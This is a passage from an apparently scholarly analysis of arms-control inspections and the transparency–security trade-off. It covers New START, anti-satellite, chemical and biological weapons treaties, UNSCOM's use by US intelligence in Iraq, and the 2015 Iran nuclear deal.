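New START did not require Russia to keep its bombers in the open. The claim that it did probably exaggerates Article X, which forbade each side to conceal things in ways that would impede monitoring by satellite. But the article exempted environmental shelters for strategic weapons, so Russia could have put its bombers under a roof. START I, which was in force from 1994 to 2009, came closer to such a requirement because it let each side ask the other to display the bombers at a chosen base in the open. New START dropped that arrangement. In any case, by June 2025 Russia had treated its verification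 duties as suspended for more than two years.

Anyone with a satellite can see aircraft parked in the open. The cover of Morić and Korda's report on monitoring without inspectors shows software detecting aeroplanes and helicopters in 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo. An inspector would have added little to what Ukraine or the United States could already learn about the bombers' locations.

An inspector could also have gathered militarily useful information, as Ryabkov's sarcastic question about checking the consequences of the attacks suggests. An attacker wants to know what it hit, what still works and how the defenders have changed their routines. Engels, a real counterpart to the theory's hypothetical air base, was under attack, and a team walking around it in early 2023 might have learned some of these things.

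### The treaty's expiry and the question of pretext

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include the return of inspectors. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and in April Mayhew and colleagues wrote that nothing had replaced it.

It is hard to establish whether Russia ended inspections because it feared for its security, since a government that wants to punish its rival also has reason to claim such a fear. *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), treats the suspension as pressure. On this view, Russia was threatening an arms race to extract concessions over Ukraine, even though it was less able than the United States to afford one.

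The dates support PISM's view. Strikes that began in December 2022 cannot have caused a refusal in August or the cancellation of a meeting in November. The breadth of the refusal supports it too, since Russia closed all its sites to inspectors. If the problem had been the bomber bases, Russia could have exempted only those and admitted inspectors to missile fields and submarine ports that nobody had attacked.

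Russia's terms for returning to New START are perhaps the best evidence that its objection was not to what inspections revealed. When Soviet officials worried about what the CargoScan X-ray system would reveal, they argued about technical details such as tapes, X-ray doses and measurements in centimetres, and experts settled the matter within a month. In 2023 Russia asked for a general easing of tensions, and Russian officials said that the United States would have to stop supporting Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms talks. Russia did not propose a safer kind of inspection, and its terms would not have changed what an inspector could see at an air base.

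The security explanation still has some support. Inspections had survived the bad relations after 2014, but in 2022 the United States was arming a country at war with Russia and giving it intelligence. In the bargaining model, the monitoring state itself acts against the host using what it learns. Here the United States could have passed the information to Ukraine, which would do the fighting. That risk existed from the first day of the invasion, months before any drone reached Engels, and a government might well complain about visas rather than admit that its bases were vulnerable. Russia also gave up the inspections while promising to keep the limits, which fits a state worried about openness but also fits one that wanted to make a gesture without paying for an arms race.

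The raid of June 2025 showed that the danger to the bombers was real, but it doesn't settle the matter either. It took place more than five years after the last American inspection, so the attackers evidently did not need recent inspection reports, though old knowledge of a base's layout may stay useful for a long time.

Judging by the public record, Moscow seems to have cited the strikes to support a decision it had already made. A broader fear of letting Ukraine's main backer into Russian bases may have influenced that decision, but no Russian statement from August 2022 expresses it. The best evidence would be internal Russian papers from that summer showing whether officers were warning about what inspectors might pass on before diplomats drafted the complaint about flights.

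Future offers could also help distinguish the two explanations. The United States could propose inspections that excluded the bomber bases, or that covered only sites beyond the reach of Ukrainian drones. Russia would have reason to consider such an offer if it feared exposure, but would reject it if it wanted leverage. If Russia readmitted inspectors after a lasting ceasefire, while its complaints about missile defence and the British and French arsenals remained unresolved, the wartime danger would look more important than it does now.

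## Anti-satellite, chemical and biological weapons

Inspectors checking a ban on anti-satellite, chemical or biological weapons often would not know whether they were looking at a weapon, because spacecraft, chemical plants and laboratories have peaceful uses that can look the same from outside. The inspectors at Votkinsk had an easier task, since they knew that anything leaving the plant in a missile canister was a weapon. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe extend the theory to this problem. Nearly every military technology has some civilian use, so they ask why some are so much harder to limit than others.

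### Two properties of a technology

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by what the object looks like, whether military and civilian versions come off similar production lines, whether armed forces deploy theirs in a recognisable way, and how fast a civilian version could become a weapon. Inspectors need more access as distinguishability falls.

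Integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology, tends to be high when the technology is cheap and has many uses. Inspections can do more damage when integration is high. If a treaty limited armed drones, for example, inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories, where they might learn the weak points of other military drones, which plants to bomb in a war, and how a company makes its batteries. A nuclear enrichment plant is usually isolated from everything else, so an inspector there learns little about tanks or aircraft.

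Combining the two properties gives four categories:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: 2 episodes (long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites) | Mainly a disclosure problem: 16 episodes (warships, aircraft, artillery and others) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Mainly a detection problem: 6 episodes (nuclear and chemical technology, early rockets and others) | "Dead zone": 5 episodes (cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970) |

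Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, and checked their list against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. They left out components and general aids such as semiconductors and electricity. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone and had no treaty, which would have overstated the support for the theory, because states had little reason to limit them anyway.

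They then wrote a case study of each technology and scored it high or low on each property. Five of the 24 technologies changed category over time, as rockets did when missiles moved into silos, so there are 29 episodes in total.

The results broadly fit the theory. States limited both technologies in the easy category. In the dead zone they reached only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. States reached some agreement on three of the six technologies with mainly a detection problem, and on 13 of the 16 with mainly a disclosure problem. Victors imposed limits on the other three in defeated countries. Where the problem was disclosure, states either did without inspectors or restricted where they could go. After the Korean War, for example, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

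### Spacecraft that could dock

Space technology offers a useful test because Vaynman and Volpe think it moved from the easiest category for arms control to the hardest within a few years. In the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the superpowers agreed without inspections not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Early satellites did few things, and their orbits and radio signals usually revealed their purpose.

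Even then, American officials considered inspecting launches. According to the online appendix to *Dual Use Deception*, they worried that Moscow would ask to inspect the launches of American spy satellites in return. They decided they could manage without inspections, partly because a few hidden bombs in orbit would hardly matter when missiles could deliver warheads more cheaply.

The Soviet Union tested an anti-satellite weapon from 1968 to 1971 and again from 1976 to 1978, and President Jimmy Carter proposed talks. *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 history from OTA, lists three rounds of talks, in Helsinki in June 1978, Bern in early 1979, and Vienna from April to June 1979.

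By then both countries had spacecraft that could approach and dock with another object in orbit, which crews needed to reach space stations. But a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also ram it or blow up next to it, and observers using ground radar cannot tell which the owner intends.

The Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown, raised the same difficulty. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put it on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused because they regarded it as a civilian vehicle, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that it would never attack a satellite. The Americans also suspected that Soviet satellites might conceal weapons.

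Vaynman and Volpe write that these disputes had stalled the talks well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The documents only partly support this. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that Carter's officials recognised a treaty would be hard to verify with existing satellites and radars, and ordered a study of new equipment. But in May 1979, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State*, the American secretary of state told the Soviet ambassador that the Vienna round was making progress and that the delegations had begun a joint draft. A government may exaggerate progress to encourage the other side, but a joint draft is hard to reconcile with complete deadlock.

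According to OTA, the Vienna round ended because both delegations needed to consult at home. They agreed that either side could ask to resume, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the American failure to ratify SALT II intervened. OTA also describes an obstacle unrelated to telling spacecraft apart. The Soviet Union had a working weapon, while the United States had a potentially better one that it had not tested. A short test ban would have suited the United States, which could have continued research on the ground, but a permanent ban might have kept it behind the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had been in a similar position when Johnson proposed the missile freeze in 1964.

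### Why Washington called inspection an unacceptable risk

Vaynman and Volpe also count 1981–82 as a failed negotiation, but this is questionable because the United States refused to negotiate on either of the draft treaties that the Soviet Union submitted to the United Nations in 1981 and 1983. Vaynman and Volpe's appendix lists only the talks of 1978–79 and 1987–89 as failures.

The drafts do show how much the Shuttle worried Moscow. The first came a few months after the Shuttle *Columbia*'s maiden flight. In *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, a memorandum for the White House, Stearman (1981) agreed with State Department analysts that the Shuttle's performance might have prompted the draft. It would have banned weapons in orbit, including on reusable crewed craft, but not weapons launched from the ground. The second draft would have banned any military use of crewed spacecraft.

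OTA thought the United States was unlikely to accept that clause, because the Shuttle launched government satellites, including those that monitored compliance with arms treaties. This suggests the trade-off had become severe, since a Soviet inspector checking the Shuttle's cargo bay for weapons might have found an American spy satellite.

President Ronald Reagan's administration gave an unusually clear official statement of the transparency–security trade-off in a report to Congress on 31 March 1984. It argued that nobody could verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Cooperative monitoring might help, but it could require Soviet access to any American spacecraft that Moscow claimed was a weapon. The administration called this "an unacceptable risk" to the secrets involved, and added that such measures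 could also harm civilian uses of space.

The report also came from a government that wanted the weapon. Congress had barred the administration from spending $19.4 million on the American anti-satellite system until 45 days after it received the report. Reagan's covering letter (Reagan Library, 1984) lists several obstacles, including verification and the ability of Soviet satellites to find targets for Soviet forces. If Washington wanted to be able to shoot those satellites down, no inspection scheme would have made a ban attractive.

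The administration made a better argument in a statement, released by the CIA, on two congressional resolutions. It pointed out that the United States depended on only a few satellites, so even a little cheating could do disproportionate harm. Cheating on the 1967 treaty had seemed much less dangerous. The two cases therefore differ in what a cheat could gain, which Vaynman and Volpe's two scores do not capture, as well as in how easily others could recognise a weapon.

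The talks of the late 1980s show the same mixture of motives. American officials stressed that a ban would need on-site inspection and were unwilling to accept the security risks, even as the superpowers were working out elaborate inspections for missiles. But the Soviet delegation had insisted since 1985 that the United States abandon its planned missile defences, and a statement reproduced by the American Presidency Project shows that the Reagan White House wanted Congress to lift its moratorium on anti-satellite tests.

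A complete ban probably could not have been verified, but a narrower limit might have been. American intelligence had detected the Soviet tests of a dedicated interceptor, and in 1984 the House of Representatives voted to block American tests unless the president certified that another country had carried one out. That condition makes sense only if the United States could expect to detect such a test. A ban on testing dedicated interceptors would still have left docking craft as a loophole, but the two governments failed to agree even on that, in good part because of their plans for their own weapons.

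### Chemical weapons and managed access

Chemical weapons are also hard to recognise. The nerve agent sarin and the industrial chemical ethylene glycol are both colourless, odourless liquids, and many civilian plants could switch fairly quickly to making poison. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, has one of the most intrusive inspection systems of any arms control agreement.

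Negotiators began work on a chemical weapons ban in 1980. In April 1984, less than three weeks after the report on anti-satellite weapons, Vice President George Bush presented an American draft in Geneva that would have opened all government-owned or government-controlled sites to inspection at short notice. Administration officials had fought over this provision. Some thought a ban would be worthless without such access, while others feared what Soviet inspectors would see at American sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. The Soviet Union complained that the rule was one-sided, since nearly every Soviet factory belonged to the government and many American ones did not.

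The Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections in 1987. As with the INF Treaty, American officials then had to face the prospect of admitting inspectors under their own proposal, and in 1991 the United States backed away from unrestricted access.

The convention provides for two main kinds of inspection. In a routine inspection, inspectors visit sites that a state has declared, such as weapons stores, destruction plants and factories that handle listed chemicals. In a challenge inspection, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a visit to any site on the other's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

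Managed access made that tolerable. If, for example, a member suspects a building inside a military aircraft factory, the inspectors can go there, but the host can first lock up papers, switch off computers and cover an unfinished aircraft. It can ask the inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of searching them all. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so that the results do not reveal what else the factory uses. If the host keeps the inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show them in some other way that the room holds nothing banned.

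In the bargaining model, these rules reduce the military advantage the monitor gains for a given chance of detection. They also reduce the chance of detection somewhat, since a cheating state can hide violations under the same cloth. The drafters tried to limit this problem by letting the host protect particular secrets while still requiring it to answer the accusation.

No state is known to have used a challenge inspection, though members have had reason to. Britain, for example, accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. The threat of a challenge may deter some cheating, but governments may also fear that a search that finds nothing will clear a guilty state, or that their rival will respond with a challenge of its own. Routine inspections have shown that companies and governments can tolerate visits to declared sites. But no one has tested whether managed access can protect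 a secret military site from a hostile inspector and still expose a violation there.

Company secrets were also a serious obstacle to chemical inspections. The chemical industry sells trillions of dollars' worth of products a year, and firms feared that inspectors would pass trade secrets to competitors. In 1967, West German officials similarly expected Moscow to use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. Vaynman and Volpe think the chemical firms came to accept inspections because domestic regulators already inspected them, and because by the 1990s the relevant processes were old and widely known. The firms also helped write the rules that protected their information.

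### The biological convention without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but provides no routine or challenge inspections. Its negotiators left out verification because they expected the Soviet Union to reject on-site inspection. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, thought they had little military use, and assumed that Moscow had few reasons to cheat. But the Soviet Union built up a large secret programme, which other governments had trouble detecting.

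During the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared facilities, and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that the measures would do little to catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

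The security concern was partly about biodefence, the research that protects soldiers and civilians against biological weapons. A rival that learned which diseases American vaccines and detectors covered would also learn which ones they missed. The commercial concern was about drug and biotechnology companies, whose most valuable asset may be a microbial strain or production method that no competitor has. American companies lobbied hard against inspections.

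If Mahley was right on both counts, this was a clear case of a severe trade-off, because the proposed visits would have revealed too much to be safe but not enough to be useful. However, the European Union supported the protocol, although its members also had large drug companies and biodefence programmes, and faced the same technology and much the same commercial risk. The United States may have had more to lose, since it spent more on biodefence and had a bigger biotechnology industry. Its new government may also have disliked this kind of treaty. It is unclear from the public statements how much each factor mattered.

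Members put verification back on the formal agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 the delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of their draft text. But the nearly finished passage on verification only lists topics that future discussions might cover, so agreeing to it would not establish inspections.

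The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026 (United Nations, *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that the whole process might collapse without agreement. A review conference follows in 2027.

### Why the two treaties differ

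Vaynman and Volpe gave chemistry and biology the same scores. In both fields, weapons work is hard to distinguish from civilian activity, the weapons have few military uses, and the technology is part of a large civilian industry. The scores alone cannot explain why the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty does not. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to the age of the industries' secrets. In the 1990s, an inspector in a chemical plant would mostly have seen familiar processes, while one in a biotechnology laboratory might have seen products that were still in development.

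A high-or-low score hides a difference in detection between chemical and biological weapons. An army needs chemical agents in bulk, so it helps to count storage tanks and weigh barrels. Harris (2019), in *Dual Use Threats*, points out that tracking quantities is a poor control for living organisms, because someone can grow a large amount of an agent from a small seed stock. Many of these organisms also occur naturally in diseased animals or soil. A biological inspector would therefore have to see more than a chemical inspector to be equally sure, and in an industry with newer secrets.

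The biological convention was also concluded earlier, in 1972, when Moscow rejected nearly all on-site inspection. The chemical convention followed in 1993, just after the Cold War. This timing explains why only the chemical convention has an inspection regime, but not why the United States rejected a verification protocol for the biological convention in 2001.

The biological convention has had some value even without inspectors. CBW Events (2026) notes that, despite the fears of many commentators, germ weapons did not become widespread in the half-century after 1972. One plausible reason is that most governments did not want them much and so had little to gain from cheating. The Soviet programme shows the danger of relying on this lack of interest, since a government can misjudge what its rival wants.

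### How far to trust the categories

Vaynman and Volpe built the data set themselves, with the help of research assistants. Their codebook has four steps: define the technology, trace its history, score its properties, and record any attempts at arms control. It also requires coders to go back and check whether a different definition would change the scores. But no step has a second person score the technology without knowing how the negotiations turned out. A coder who knows that the anti-satellite talks failed may be more likely to see a docking craft as indistinguishable from a weapon.

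The problem is clearest for chemistry and biology, which received identical scores. Vaynman and Volpe therefore used the debates over each treaty to judge whether military or commercial concerns had counted for more. They then placed chemistry among the detection problems and biology since 1953 in the dead zone. They are open about this method, but it means that each classification depends partly on the negotiations it was supposed to explain.

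With so few cases, the choice matters. This is how many technologies came under some agreement if one rule applies to both:

| How to sort chemistry and biology since 1953 | Dead zone | Mainly a detection problem |
|---|---|---|
| As Vaynman and Volpe did | 1 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| Both by their few military uses | 0 of 4 | 4 of 7 |
| Both by their many civilian uses | 2 of 6 | 2 of 5 |

Under the second rule, the dead zone looks even less favorable to arms control than before, but the theory would then have predicted inspections for biological weapons, and there are none. Under the third, the difference between the categories nearly disappears, and the Chemical Weapons Convention becomes a serious counterexample because it has intrusive inspections where they should be least acceptable.

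The result for distinguishability is more robust. States reached agreements on 15 of the 18 technologies that were easy to recognise and on only 4 of the 11 that were not, and moving chemistry or biology between the two lower categories does not change those numbers. Integration has a much weaker effect on whether an agreement exists. However, Vaynman and Volpe expect it to affect mainly the kind of monitoring states accept, and the confined inspections of aircraft and tanks support this.

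They also acknowledge that technology is only one influence and that they are holding politics constant in theory, which is much harder to do in practice. Their best evidence comes from space technology, which changed while the rivals stayed the same, but relations between Washington and Moscow and their plans for weapons changed over the same years. They go too far when they call the verification problem in every round of anti-satellite talks insurmountable, since the governments never tried very hard to solve it.

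Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, where they suggest states should limit behaviour instead of possession. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war while leaving countries free to stockpile them. Victims could detect a gas attack without inspecting factories, but only after it had happened.

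## Inspections in Iraq and Iran

Iraq and Iran admitted inspectors from international bodies, whereas the superpowers had sent their own inspectors to each other's missile sites. In theory, an international body can report whether a state is complying and keep everything else it learns confidential. In Iraq, American intelligence infiltrated the inspection body and used it to spy on the regime. In Iran, Israel and the United States bombed plants that inspectors had visited for years, and Iran then barred inspectors from those plants.

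### Why Washington wanted to see so much

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council banned it from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The Council assigned the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee the end of the nuclear programme and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check the rest. Economic sanctions would stay in place until Iraq had disarmed.

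The United States had little reason to trust its own satellites and spies. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter on Iraq, recounts that American officials discovered the full size of the Iraqi nuclear programme only after the war. The programme had included a crash effort to build a bomb within six months. Coe and Vaynman rate Iraq's temptation to cheat as very high because Iraq had come close to a bomb, still had the scientists, and would have transformed its position if it had succeeded.

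Iraq kept hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one until August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, fled to Jordan and told inspectors about them. By then Iraq had secretly destroyed its weapons, but the defection led American officials to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. American intelligence relied almost entirely on that presumption when it concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons.

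Some scholars argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that the UN could have blanketed the country with inspectors for far less than the war cost. They point to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that settled the question at modest expense after the 2003 invasion. But this comparison overstates what inspections could have shown, because the Survey Group worked after the regime had fallen, with the regime's files and many of its officials in American hands, and inspectors under Saddam would not have had that access.

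### One office with two secrets

The Special Security Organization hid Iraq's weapons work from inspectors and also protected Saddam Hussein. To confirm that it had stopped hiding this work, inspectors would have had to search its buildings and question its officers, who knew how Saddam's guards were organised and where he was likely to be.

The palaces posed the same problem. They were numerous and large enough to hide serious weapons work, so inspectors could hardly leave them out, but Saddam lived in them. Cordesman (1998), an American military analyst, listed the security service among possible targets for air strikes and cited reports that it controlled an operations room in the palace that coordinated Saddam's protection.

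These secrets mattered because the United States was trying to bring Saddam down. A declassified CIA paper describes a regime with many of the conditions that make a coup likely, held together by a multilayered security apparatus. A policy paper from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that plenty of Iraqis wanted to be rid of the regime and that its effective security organs were the main obstacle to overthrowing it. A thorough inspector would have found out things that anyone planning a coup would have wanted to know.

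After Kamil's defection, UNSCOM began to investigate what it called the concealment mechanism, meaning the people who moved and hid the evidence. This led it to the units that guarded Saddam, although it had not set out to study them. Saddam had good reason to be alarmed, even though the inspectors were right to look there.

### How American intelligence used the inspectors

In 1996 and 1997, UN inspectors in Iraq carried commercial radio equipment that recorded the coded communications of Saddam's innermost security forces. Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis, according to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999). *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reported that in March 1998 UNSCOM switched to a secret American system to which only a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians and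 New Zealanders had full access. The Americans gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the intelligence relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* (Arms Control Today).

UNSCOM had at least asked for that help, but it apparently knew nothing of a second operation, described in Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters, and hid antennas in the equipment to pick up transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman who refused to discuss whether UNSCOM had been told about the operation, but insisted that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM.

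The evidence that inspections helped coup plotters is weaker. Coe and Vaynman say the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with the plotters. According to IPS's *No Signs of Thaw on Iraq* (1999), Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned from UNSCOM in August 1998, claimed that as many as nine CIA officials worked with UNSCOM while a plot was under way. Ritter had fallen out with Washington when he made this claim, and the overlap in dates does not prove that the inspections helped the plotters.

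Officials denied the worst of this. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) reported that Butler, when asked whether UNSCOM had facilitated spying, answered "Absolutely not!" *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that Clinton administration officials called the intelligence a by-product of the inspectors' work and denied that it was part of an effort to overthrow Saddam. The officials also blamed Iraq for letting the same institutions guard both its weapons and its regime. This was a fair description of the problem, but it would not have reassured Saddam, because intelligence collected incidentally was as dangerous to him as intelligence collected to overthrow him.

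In December 1998, after Iraq had stopped cooperating and the inspectors had left, American and British forces bombed Iraq for four nights in Operation Desert Fox. The stated aim was to set back Iraq's weapons programmes and reduce its threat to its neighbours. The defence analyst William Arkin obtained the list of 100 targets and spoke to almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. Only 13 of the targets were weapons facilities, while 35 were air defences and three were army bases. The other 49 were parts of the regime itself: palaces, secret police, guard units, communications and party offices.

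Arkin reported that the folders UNSCOM had compiled to inspect particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used to bomb them. In 1991 the United States hit only two installations connected with Saddam's protection. In 1998 such installations made up a fifth of the target list, including the barracks of individual battalions. Arkin relied largely on unnamed sources, but his account is still the most direct public evidence in any of these cases that a monitoring state used inspection results to attack the host. Iraq seems to have suffered the harm that states fear, according to the theory.

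UNSCOM was supposed to be the neutral third party that might ease the trade-off. It failed partly because it had no intelligence service of its own. Once Iraq began hiding things well, UNSCOM needed eavesdropping equipment, which the United States would lend only if it could control who saw the results. Gordon Oehler, a former CIA official, told Weiner that letting in the French, the Chinese or the Russians "would kill it". This dependence made it hard for UNSCOM to keep Iraq's secrets from the United States, and any monitor that borrows its best tools from one of the rivals will have the same problem.

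### What the tapes and the blocked visits show

Coe and Vaynman take much of their evidence from the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who used recordings of Saddam's meetings that American forces captured in 2003. On the tapes, senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's internal security. Koblentz also found that almost all the inspection visits Iraq obstructed involved the palaces, the Special Security Organization or similar sites. These sites also caused the worst arguments in negotiations.

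The pattern of obstruction is weaker evidence than it seems. The same office guarded Saddam and hid the weapons, so a regime hiding weapons would have kept inspectors out of the same places. But Iraq turned out to have no such weapons by the late 1990s, so it was more likely protecting information about Saddam's guards.

Few people in Washington at the time thought Iraq was resisting inspections to protect the regime's security, though some intelligence analysts suggested that this might partly explain its behavior. In 1999, Weiner estimated that defiance had cost Iraq perhaps $150 billion in lost oil revenue and wondered how much more pain it would endure "to hide its secret cache", which did not exist.

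*Sanctions with Inspectors* uses many of the same recordings but argues that Saddam defied the inspectors mainly because he expected punishment whatever he did. In August 1991 he told advisers that once an enemy has decided to hurt you, changing your behaviour will not reduce the harm. He later described his choice as sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. At a meeting shortly before Iraq expelled the inspectors, he assured his colleagues that no hidden weapons remained: "We have nothing; not even one screw."

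Saddam's pessimism had some basis. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that Iraq should get sanctions relief if it met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to seek the overthrow of the Iraqi government. In the bargaining model, B complies because A offers it a better settlement for doing so. If A will not make that offer, B has no reason to comply, even if inspections are perfectly safe.

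The two explanations seem to fit different years. Until 1995, Iraq mostly hid evidence of old weapons programmes. In September 1991 it tried to stop inspectors from leaving a site with papers on its nuclear weapons work. It stripped a centrifuge laboratory down to the studs, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica without traces of enriched uranium. None of these actions protected Saddam's bodyguards. Officials admitted only what they thought the inspectors already knew, because they feared new admissions would bring more punishment. When Kamil's defection made secrecy pointless, they packed documents into boxes, left them in a henhouse on his chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there.

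Koblentz's explanation is the stronger one from 1996, when the inspectors began trying to inspect the palaces and the security units. The two fears also reinforced each other, because a ruler might accept some personal danger to get sanctions lifted but would be unlikely to accept it for nothing in return.

An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) offers a simpler explanation. It argues that Saddam learned early on that he could expect nothing worse than continued sanctions and very limited strikes if he obstructed inspections. That probably explains why he dared to do it, but not why the obstruction was concentrated around his own guards.

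### Whether Saddam was bluffing Iran

For years after the invasion, the usual explanation for Iraq's resistance to inspectors was that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had weapons of mass destruction, and a clean report would have ended the bluff. *Beware of Dog*, an essay in a student journal, argues for this explanation using Saddam's public behaviour and his interrogations by the FBI.

Koblentz found no evidence for this theory and plenty against it, according to Coe and Vaynman. *Sanctions with Inspectors* found no new evidence for it either. In the recordings, Saddam and his advisers complain that nobody will certify Iraq's disarmament, which would be odd if they wanted the world to remain unsure whether Iraq had disarmed. When inspectors returned in November 2002, their chief, Hans Blix, saw an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and provide people to interview.

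Saddam may also have thought that Washington already knew the truth. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reported that senior aides told interrogators he was convinced the CIA knew he had no illicit weapons. This is compatible with the bluff, because he could have hoped to fool Tehran while assuming that Washington was not fooled. But it would help explain why he never treated inspections as a way to reassure the Americans.

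In June 2004 Saddam, then a prisoner, told an FBI agent that he had kept inspectors out because of Iran, and that the inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to do Iraq the most damage. This is the best-known evidence for the bluff, but it can also be read as a fear of exposing real weaknesses, which is the transparency–security trade-off with Iran as the enemy. His account is not very reliable evidence for either reading, because he gave it in captivity and after the fact.

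The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to preserve the ability to rebuild his weapons while appearing to cooperate. The CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), part of the group's report, describes him as wanting sanctions lifted while keeping his regime secure. Washington was therefore right that a single clean inspection would not be enough. It needed lasting monitoring, which is worse than a single inspection for a ruler who fears being watched.

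### Whether safe inspections would have prevented the war

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam would have accepted inspections, however intrusive, if they had not endangered him. In their account, the United States could then have verified that Iraq had disarmed, and there would have been no war in 2003.

The winter before the war was a partial test of this. A new UN inspection body could enter any site in Iraq, including the palaces, and it searched one in Baghdad within a week of starting work. It found no stocks of banned weapons, though it ordered Iraq to destroy some missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003. The test was limited because the inspectors had been there for less than four months and still had unanswered questions about old stocks, but it suggests that access alone would not have satisfied President George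 W. Bush.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* collects evidence that Bush had decided to remove Saddam long before the invasion. In April 2002 he told an interviewer, "I have made up my mind that Saddam needs to go." In July his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, told the diplomat Richard Haass not to bother discussing the subject. The final American ultimatum demanded that Saddam leave the country, but Bush said privately that American forces would enter Iraq even if he did.

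Some people in Washington worried more that inspections would succeed than that they would fail. Brookings' 2002 testimony *War Against Saddam's Regime* noted that Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld appeared to doubt the plan to try inspections first. A pre-war paper from the Washington Institute warned that if inspectors returned and found little, governments would lose the will to keep monitoring Iraq. That was a reasonable worry about a regime that meant to rearm, but it meant that no inspection result would have helped Iraq.

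Some evidence points the other way. In February 2002 Bush wondered aloud whether Saddam would change if he thought he faced overthrow, which suggests that a deal was still conceivable. Bush also had to persuade other people. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) pointed out that Bush and Congress strongly backed regime change but no other member of the Security Council had made it official policy. The British government in particular justified the war to its Parliament by citing Iraq's weapons.

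The effect of safe inspections therefore depends on when they would have begun. If Iraq had been able to open everything from 1991 without endangering Saddam, American analysts would have had years of direct observation by 2002 instead of a presumption. The case for war would have been much harder to make, and perhaps impossible to make in London. Safe inspections that began in late 2002 would probably have changed little. Coe and Vaynman's confident claim that the war would not have happened assumes that Washington mainly wanted the weapons gone. Albright's statement and the 1998 law show that by then it also wanted Saddam gone, which inspections could not have achieved.

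### What the 2015 deal opened in Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material.

For 15 years, IAEA inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant at Natanz daily. For 20 years they could monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and for 25 years they could monitor uranium ore production. To build a bomb from undeclared material, Iran would therefore have had to duplicate the whole chain in secret, from mine to centrifuge.

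The rules for military bases were much narrower. If the agency suspected nuclear work at an undeclared site, it first had to give its reasons and ask Iran to explain. If the explanation did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, and the two sides had 14 days to agree. If they did not, a commission of eight members had seven days to decide by five votes, and Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, the European Union and the three European states had five votes between them, so Russia, China and Iran could not block a visit. But the process could take 24 days, which was enough time for Iran to remove computers or equipment for testing explosives, though traces of uranium would be difficult to remove.

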